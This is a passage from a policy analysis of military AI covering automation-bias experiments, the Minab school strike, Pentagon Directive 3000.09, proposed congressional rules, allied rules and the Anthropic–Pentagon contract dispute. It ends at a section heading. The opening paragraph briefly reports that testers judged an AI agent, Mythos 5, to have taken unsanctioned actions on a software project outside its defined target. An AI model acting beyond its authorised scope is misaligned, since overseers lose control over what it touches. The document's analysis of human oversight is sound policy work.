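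The ministry has to set the limits that testers check an agent against. AISI could call Mythos 5's actions unsanctioned because the exercise had a defined target and the software project was outside it. If a headquarters gives an agent access to its networks without writing down which systems it may touch, which people it may contact and when it must stop, testers can't tell which actions are violations.

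## Does human supervision make up for an unreliable system?

Armed forces often answer doubts about an AI system by pointing out that a person approves each decision. That person can plausibly catch the system's mistakes, since people and software tend to err in different ways, but only under demanding conditions. The person needs time to examine each proposal, and information that did not come from the software. An analyst who checks a proposed target against the same database the software used will naturally find that the target matches the database. The person also needs the authority to refuse, and some knowledge of when the system errs, because nobody can examine every proposal equally closely.

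The time available to review each target depends partly on staffing. At the pace of the US strikes on Iran, about one target every four minutes, a two-hour review of each would need about 29 reviewers on duty day and night. But forces often buy this software to reduce staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice a mistake.

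### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

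Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

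People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers in 18 percent of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

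Switching is not always a mistake, though. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly been tested extensively. The curve is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often AI misleads them.

In the later study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured errors more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. These estimates account for differences in age, sex, skill at the task, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Military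 training may explain the gap, but the study can't show that it does.

The result probably overstates how well human supervision works. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst working through a list of suggested targets sees the software's answer first. The 8.3 percent also excludes cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they were about as accurate in the easier rounds, they would have ended up with a wrong answer roughly three in ten times when the advice was wrong.

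The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, about the same rate as the civilians. That figure is hard to interpret. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes cases where cadets kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, but a fielded system might be wrong only one time in a hundred, which could make people less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 good proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

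### Patriot and Aegis crews

Training and doctrine also affect how much people defer to a machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. Aegis has automatic and semi-automatic modes much like Patriot's, but the two services use them differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that crews trained through rote drills with little practice in judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar track, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction, and tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a doubtful contact. The Patriot crew that shot down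 a British Tornado in 2003 approved the shot themselves, so having a person in the decision did not prevent it. They might have questioned the aircraft's failure to identify itself as friendly if they had expected such faults.

Scepticism about a system is also risky, because people may overrule it when it is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

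The comparison shows that two forces can use similar machines very differently, but it is weak evidence that the Navy's way is safer. It rests on a few accidents, and a Patriot battery facing ballistic missiles has less time to deliberate than a ship watching an airliner. The 1991 manual also came after the Vincennes incident, so it may not describe what that crew had learned. Under the manual's last resort, the crew must assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not answer correctly, which would not have protected the Tornado either.

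### The strike on a school in Minab

Several armed forces now use decision-support systems to choose targets. Israel used two in Gaza, called Gospel and Lavender. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to review each target from Lavender. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think these reports were probably wrong and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important human judgement before operators reviewed any targets.

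The war in Iran offers a more fully reported case. On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), US officials told The New York Times that investigators had found the United States responsible.

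Different reporters agree that the targeting data was old. The school's site had been part of the Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. An analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but investigators found that nobody saw the note because the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Most of these sources are anonymous, but they describe compatible failures.

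Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but its part in this strike is disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who said that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the causes those officials gave as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, though its headline mentions only AI.

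Both accounts could be true if analysts put the compound on the list years ago and Maven later proposed it for attack. The language model Claude fed information into Maven, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets. There is no public evidence that Claude helped choose this one. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said that month he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

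If Petraeus is right, humans approved the strike, probably more than once. Albergotti's sources say that military lawyers scrutinise the target list and that reviewers recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the target. Another approval based on the same record would probably have added little. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar quoted in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), blames people who failed to update a database and others who “built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal”.

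The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using more AI can make sense even after this strike, because software can compare thousands of old and new images. Albergotti points out that even an internet search could have revealed the school. The extra check will help if it uses fresh data from outside the targeting database.

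### What the rival standards ask of people

Diplomats, officials and scholars have proposed several standards for how far people must be involved. None has a settled definition, but they ask for different things:

| Standard | What the operator does | What the commander does |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Understands each attack and can stop it | Uses only weapons that operators can control in this way |
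| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Exercises as much judgement as the weapon and situation require, which may be none at the moment of firing | Decides where, when and against what to use the weapon |
| Meaningful human command | Supervises the machine within the commander's limits | Sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and answers for the result |

Suppose an armed version of the reconnaissance drone loses its radio link over enemy territory. On a strict reading of meaningful human control, it must not attack, because nobody can stop it. Under the US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", a commander might allow it to attack if he or she had decided beforehand that the area contained only enemy vehicles and that tests supported using the drone there. Under meaningful human command, the commander might tell the drone to stop vehicles from crossing a bridge before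 dawn, set limits on the risk to civilians, and leave the method to the drone.

Hepworth and colleagues, who propose the command standard, object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. They draw on mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons also now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the older phrase.

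Mission command works among people because the commander has reason to trust a subordinate's competence and the subordinate understands what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A drone's commander would have to rely on measured error rates instead, so the command standard requires more evidence about the machine than the control standard does.

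A different weakness of the control standard is that a force can appear to meet it simply by having someone press a button. The US wording avoids a fixed procedure, but "appropriate" leaves largely open how much human judgment is required. The US standard is also for weapons, whereas Maven proposes targets for people to approve. In Minab, the missing safeguard was a new check of the site, and none of the three phrases specifies who must do one.

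### Measures that help, and how reliable the system has to be

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. A targeting tool could do this by asking the analyst to identify a building from a recent image before it shows the software's label. Explanations from the software are a less reliable way to prevent misplaced trust. They can increase it when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

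The evidence for displaying uncertainty is weaker. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent), while the description made little difference to civilians. So trained people may pay attention to a statement of reliability. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and it still influenced the cadets. A confidence figure that is wrong in winter could mislead them in the same way.

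Only indirect evidence supports training on known errors, namely the cadets' results and the contrast between Patriot and Aegis crews. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on AI more than people with almost none, which is a reason for caution about short courses. Their study compared different people and did not follow the same people through a course, so a force would have to test its own training.

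Alerts are easy to add, but people can easily ignore them. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several warnings to keep hold of the wheel. Tesla made its alerts more prominent in December 2023, and by the following April the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether that had worked. In response to the reports from Minab, a force could go further than alerts and block approval of any target whose record is more than, say, a year old until someone has attached a recent image and described what it shows. This would slow an air campaign, and commanders would want an override for emergencies. The force could at least record who used the override and why.

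A force can also measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting wrong targets in an exercise. If the reviewers catch all of 59 independent planted errors, the force can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such errors. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so the planted errors should appear without warning during ordinary work, with a safeguard to keep them out of real orders.

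Even good reviewers cannot rescue every system. If $e$ is the share of the software's proposals that are wrong and $m$ is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers approve, a force that can tolerate at most a share $t$ of proposals being both wrong and approved needs

$$e \times m \le t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \le \frac{t}{m}$$

Suppose a force will accept 1 wrong approval per 1,000 proposals, or 13 in a campaign of 13,000. Without review, the software could be wrong at most once in 1,000 proposals. If reviewers miss three errors in ten, as the cadets may have done, it can be wrong at most once in 300. Supervision of this quality therefore allows the software an error rate only about three times higher.

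Better software may also make reviewers less careful. If the software's error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, but the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 30 to 60 percent, wrong approvals fall from 15 per 1,000 proposals to 6. They would fall to 3 if reviewers still missed only 30 percent of errors.

How reliable a system must be depends on how easily its users can spot its errors. A program that suggests 100 possible missile sites, 95 of which are barns, can still be useful if an analyst can recognise a barn at a glance. But a program that errs only once in 100 times may be unacceptable if the analyst cannot tell its mistakes from its correct answers. The aircraft experiments do not show how reliable a system must be, because they varied what people heard about the adviser's testing, not how often it was right.

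*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, because brittleness and opacity come from its design. Forces can still hire reviewers, update databases and change procedures after that, and most of the failures reported in Minab were in these areas. But if a system gives its operators ten seconds to decide and no second source of information, more training will not give them more time or another source, so the buyer has to test the people and the software together before signing the contract.

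## What rules do governments set for their own armed forces?

A government's rules for its own forces determine who must approve a weapon before troops receive it, and what evidence those people must see. The most detailed public example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

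### One drone under Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Army wants to put a warhead on the reconnaissance drone and use it to destroy enemy combat vehicles on farmland in summer. The directive didn't apply to the unarmed version because it excludes unarmed aircraft and vehicles, along with cyber weapons, mines, and software that isn't part of a weapon system. For the armed version, the main question is who picks the targets.

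If an operator marks three vehicles on a screen and the drone homes in on them, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. If the operator draws a box on a map and sends the drone to destroy any enemy tank inside it, the drone is an autonomous weapon system and normally needs senior review. The drone is still semi-autonomous if the operator chooses a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A general type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group.

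Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review:

- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

A Patriot battery operating in automatic mode to protect a base from missiles would probably qualify for the directive's exemption for base defence. It could then enter service today without senior review, even though Patriots have caused some of the best-documented friendly-fire deaths. The directive's rules on testing, training and legal checks would still apply.

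The armed drone is for attack, so no exemption fits. It has to pass two reviews:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the drone, its controls and the training let them do so |
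| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability, and shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly to correct faults |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

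Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can build early prototypes before the first set of signatures. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Army bought it. A commander could not take the drone to war without the second set of signatures, even if it were called a prototype.

The directive sets no numerical limits for any of these checks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the work of setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Reviewers could approve a drone that wrongly attacks 1 in 100 civilian vehicles, or require a rate no higher than 1 in 10,000, and comply with the directive either way.

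An approval lapses if the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials reviewed. Flying over snowbound towns would probably require a new review. Retraining the network every week might also require one, but the directive gives no measure of when a retrained network has become substantially different. Either way, the Army would have to test that each update had not degraded critical safety features.

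In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The separate duties to test the drone, check its legality and train its operators still apply under a waiver. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026.

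If the drone cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. The directive is less clear about what people must do after a failure. It provides for data collection and monitoring once a weapon is in service, but it does not require commanders to report unintended engagements to a central office, and it sets no penalties. It does make the Army responsible for proper design, testing and training, and commanders responsible for using the drone as its approval allows. A commander who sent the drone over a town in January without a new approval would be in breach. If the drone hit an ambulance because nobody had thought to exclude ambulances, the fault would lie more with the Army and the officials who signed the approval.

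### The overdue rewrite and the dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, had warned that the update might radically change the American approach.

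Much of the argument about the rewrite concerns definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, and still counts as semi-autonomous, a weapon that searches an area and chooses among the vehicles it finds could avoid senior review. Tan wants the Pentagon to settle such cases, and says it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

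"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition either. Tan cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Flexibility is reasonable for a standard that has to cover both a missile interceptor and an armed drone, but it also makes breaches hard to prove. The directive does not ban any category of weapon, and Tan points out that the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying fully autonomous weapons for attack, although no report suggests that it is.

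*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials wrongly look for autonomy in the drone, when the software that commands many drones may decide which targets to strike. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator.

The directive's existing text may already cover a network of drones directed by a program, if officials treat the whole network as the weapon. The text defines an operator as a person. If a program assigns targets to 40 drones and nobody approves the list, no operator has selected the targets, so the program and the drones together fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Stating in the directive that the network counts as one weapon would still help, because a programme office that wants to avoid review has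 reason to describe each drone separately.

Bondar and Mande also propose, more broadly, that the directive cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This could include a program that decides which battery gets ammunition, and three senior officials could not review every such agent. The narrower wording, however, would leave out Maven as long as a person approves each target, as David Petraeus believes one did before the strike on the school in Minab.

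A House proposal addresses that gap more directly. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines are weaker than a senior review, but they could specify what an analyst must check before approving a proposed target.

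### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, on 10 June 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), the draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law, with standards for human judgment and testing and a list of prohibited uses. If the draft became law, Congress would have to pass new legislation to change these rules, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself.

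The Arms Control Association traces most of the framework to a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The framework is not hostile to autonomous weapons, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It also lists features that a system must have:

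- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The features for supervision may be stricter than the directive, which treats weapons with a supervising operator as only one kind of autonomous weapon. A drone that loses its radio link over enemy territory can't receive an order to stop, but it could have a timer that ends its search after ten minutes, or an instruction to fly home when the link fails. The forces most interested in autonomy want it because the enemy jams their links, so it would matter a great deal to them whether a timer counts as a way to intervene.

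A drone can record the picture it analysed, the version of its network, the confidence it gave each label and the threshold for attack. Investigators can then run the same network on the same picture and confirm what it did. They can't recover its "logic" in the sense of readable reasons, because nobody wrote any. If the drone destroys itself when it hits its target, the record is lost unless the drone transmits it first, and a jammed drone may be unable to transmit.

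The framework's test standard repeats the directive almost word for word, but the Pentagon's test office would now be legally required to enforce it.

The incident repository is a more substantial addition. It would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses from across the armed forces. Suppose a drone has a fault that occurs once in 2,000 flights, and 20 units each fly that model 200 times a year. A single unit has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault in a year, and would probably dismiss it as a fluke if it did. Together, the 20 units have an 86 percent chance of seeing it at least once and a 59 percent chance of seeing it at least twice. The repository would also need to record the number of flights, so that analysts can calculate a failure rate. Crews will report near misses only if doing so doesn't routinely damage their careers.

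The draft prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. A rule about the launch decision would also not necessarily cover a model that advises a president to launch, or software that reports an incoming attack, though a person with minutes to act might rely heavily on either.

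Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes two other prohibitions. The Pentagon could not use the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. The reach of the ban on lethal force depends on the same undefined phrase. The required features give a court or an inspector something more definite to check.

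### The defence bill on 8 December 2026

None of this was law by 8 December. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. A Senate motion to move towards debate on the bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such a motion needs 60 votes.

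Both chambers released texts of the defence bill on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) noted that they had not settled everything. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes the House text as a 4,110-page final version, which the House Rules Committee planned to take up the next day. The Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government after that Friday.

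It is harder to say how much of the Senate framework the compromise kept. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the parts on procurement and on research and testing mentions human judgment or an incident repository. One section does concern a "test and evaluation repository", but it is listed alongside regional test hubs and appears to be about test facilities, not accidents. These headings don't settle the matter, because Congress may put AI rules much later in a defence bill, as it did in the act for fiscal 2026, which set up its AI steering committee in Section 1535.

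### How a principle becomes practice

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive makes these principles binding on autonomous weapons. An AI system is reliable if it has well-defined uses and the Pentagon tests it for those uses throughout its life. That definition is too general for engineers to build to, so other people have to turn it into more specific requirements.

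For the armed drone, the Army could start with the reconnaissance version's requirement, including the limit of 1 in 100 civilian vehicles wrongly flagged. A contract clause would then oblige the supplier to meet those figures, hand over its test records and give notice before changing the network. Crowell & Moring expect the four themes of NSPM-11 (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) to appear in contracts too. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises assurance in the memorandum as AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A contracting officer could enforce "steerable" only if the contract defined it with a measurable limit, such as two seconds for the drone to obey an order to break off.

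The test has to be long enough to show that the drone meets the limit in the contract. If the drone flies past 299 civilian vehicles and flags none of them, the Army can be 95 percent confident that it meets the limit of 1 in 100. A drone that only just met the limit would pass that test one time in 20, while one with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about three times in four. The supplier therefore has to do much better than the contract requires or pay for a longer test. The Army and the supplier should agree on the test before they sign, or they will argue about it when the drone fails.

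Sign-off makes a named official responsible for the result. It is useful only if that official can refuse, and sees the failures as well as the summary. Training then teaches the people who fly the drone about its limits. Under the directive, the Army has to certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do. For this drone, they would need to know, for example, that its error rate over snow is unknown. Finally, if an incident report shows a problem in the field, such as the drone marking ambulances as military, someone has to rewrite the requirement.

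In 2022 the Pentagon chose an office to oversee its responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Programme offices and the individual services do much of the work of applying the principles themselves, but the vacancies leave few people outside those programmes who could notice when someone skips a step.

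### Britain, NATO and China

The British Ministry of Defence published its main rules, JSP 936 on dependable AI, in November 2024. They cover AI throughout defence, including office software and targeting tools, whereas the American directive covers only weapon systems. A tool that only proposes targets therefore needs its own assessment under the British rules. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

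This makes it clearer in Britain than in the United States who is accountable for decision-support software. Like the Pentagon, Britain lets each project set its own acceptable error rate. Britain also has established ways of investigating accidents, such as the RAF board that examined the loss of the Tornado, but a mistaken strike on foreign civilians, proposed by software and approved by an officer, might not lead to the same kind of inquiry.

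NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Several closely follow the Pentagon's. Reliability again means well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life, and governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles call for clear human responsibility but leave members to name the people responsible. Members own most of the weapons, so they run the tests, and the alliance has no penalty for a member that tests badly. The principles may matter most when allies share targets, since a Dutch officer who receives a target from an American system has reason to ask how that system was tested.

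In a 2022 paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban is usually read as covering only weapons with all five features. An armed drone could therefore choose and attack its own targets and still be acceptable if it had an off switch. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would restrict China little.

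For weapons outside the ban, the Chinese paper supports human control and compliance with the laws of war, but does not specify what tests a weapon must pass. China is not known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that names the officials who approve a weapon. It may have strict internal rules, but outsiders cannot compare them with the American ones or tell whether its forces follow them.

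### Speed and review

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for a nominee to lead the command by 7 January 2027 and for the command to start work by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. A provision in the Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill would permit a similar command, according to the committee's summary.

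The Pentagon is also seeking much more money for autonomous warfare. Bondar and Mande report that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced the Replicator programme, began in late 2025 with $225 million. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much.

Bondar and Mande's case for speed starts with the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A typical mission with one small drone takes three to six people, and jamming can cut the link to the pilot. More autonomous drones would need fewer people and keep working when the link fails. Autonomy could also keep soldiers out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande add that an army learns from using its weapons, so a country that waits falls behind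 those already using them.

They are less convincing about how far behind the United States is. In one passage they write that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. In another they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. The need for haste is much greater if the second account is right.

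Senator Ruben Gallego argued for review in a letter to Hegseth a week after the presidential memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He argues that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then restrict American access to bases and airspace. An enemy could gain by using deception to make a hastily fielded weapon cause such an accident. This argument should matter even to an official who cares only about military power, because losing an air base may harm the United States more than getting a weapon six months late.

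Neither the letter nor the CSIS paper gives figures for how long a senior review takes, so it is hard to know how much time a weaker directive would save. Some of the delay clearly has other causes. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) covers a Pentagon memo meant to shorten the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons are already exempt from the directive's senior review because they defend bases under an operator's supervision.

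Some of what the advocates of speed want is compatible with the directive. Bondar and Mande urge the military to start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Pentagon could also speed up updates without dropping the review. When officials approve a drone, they could agree on a set of pictures and test flights that every later version has to pass. An update that passed would stay within the original approval, and one that failed would go back to the officials. They would need to add new cases whenever the enemy changed its camouflage, or the tests would soon be out of date.

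The new command's powers are a more serious problem. According to a Senate staff member quoted by Breaking Defense, the committee's bill would give the command some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment. Combining these powers would help engineers fix a fault soon after a unit finds it. But the command would judge weapons it had helped to buy, under a mission that rewards building them quickly. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to cut the budget of its independent test office.

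## Who sets limits from outside the armed forces?

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, so a limit has to come at least partly from outside to survive a change of leadership. In 2026 Anthropic tried to set two contractual limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The resulting dispute went to two federal courts, which reached opposite results.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

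Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a policy that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

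The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a general policy. His memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Under that clause, a supplier can't forbid any use that the law permits.

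Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

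Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

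### The case for each side

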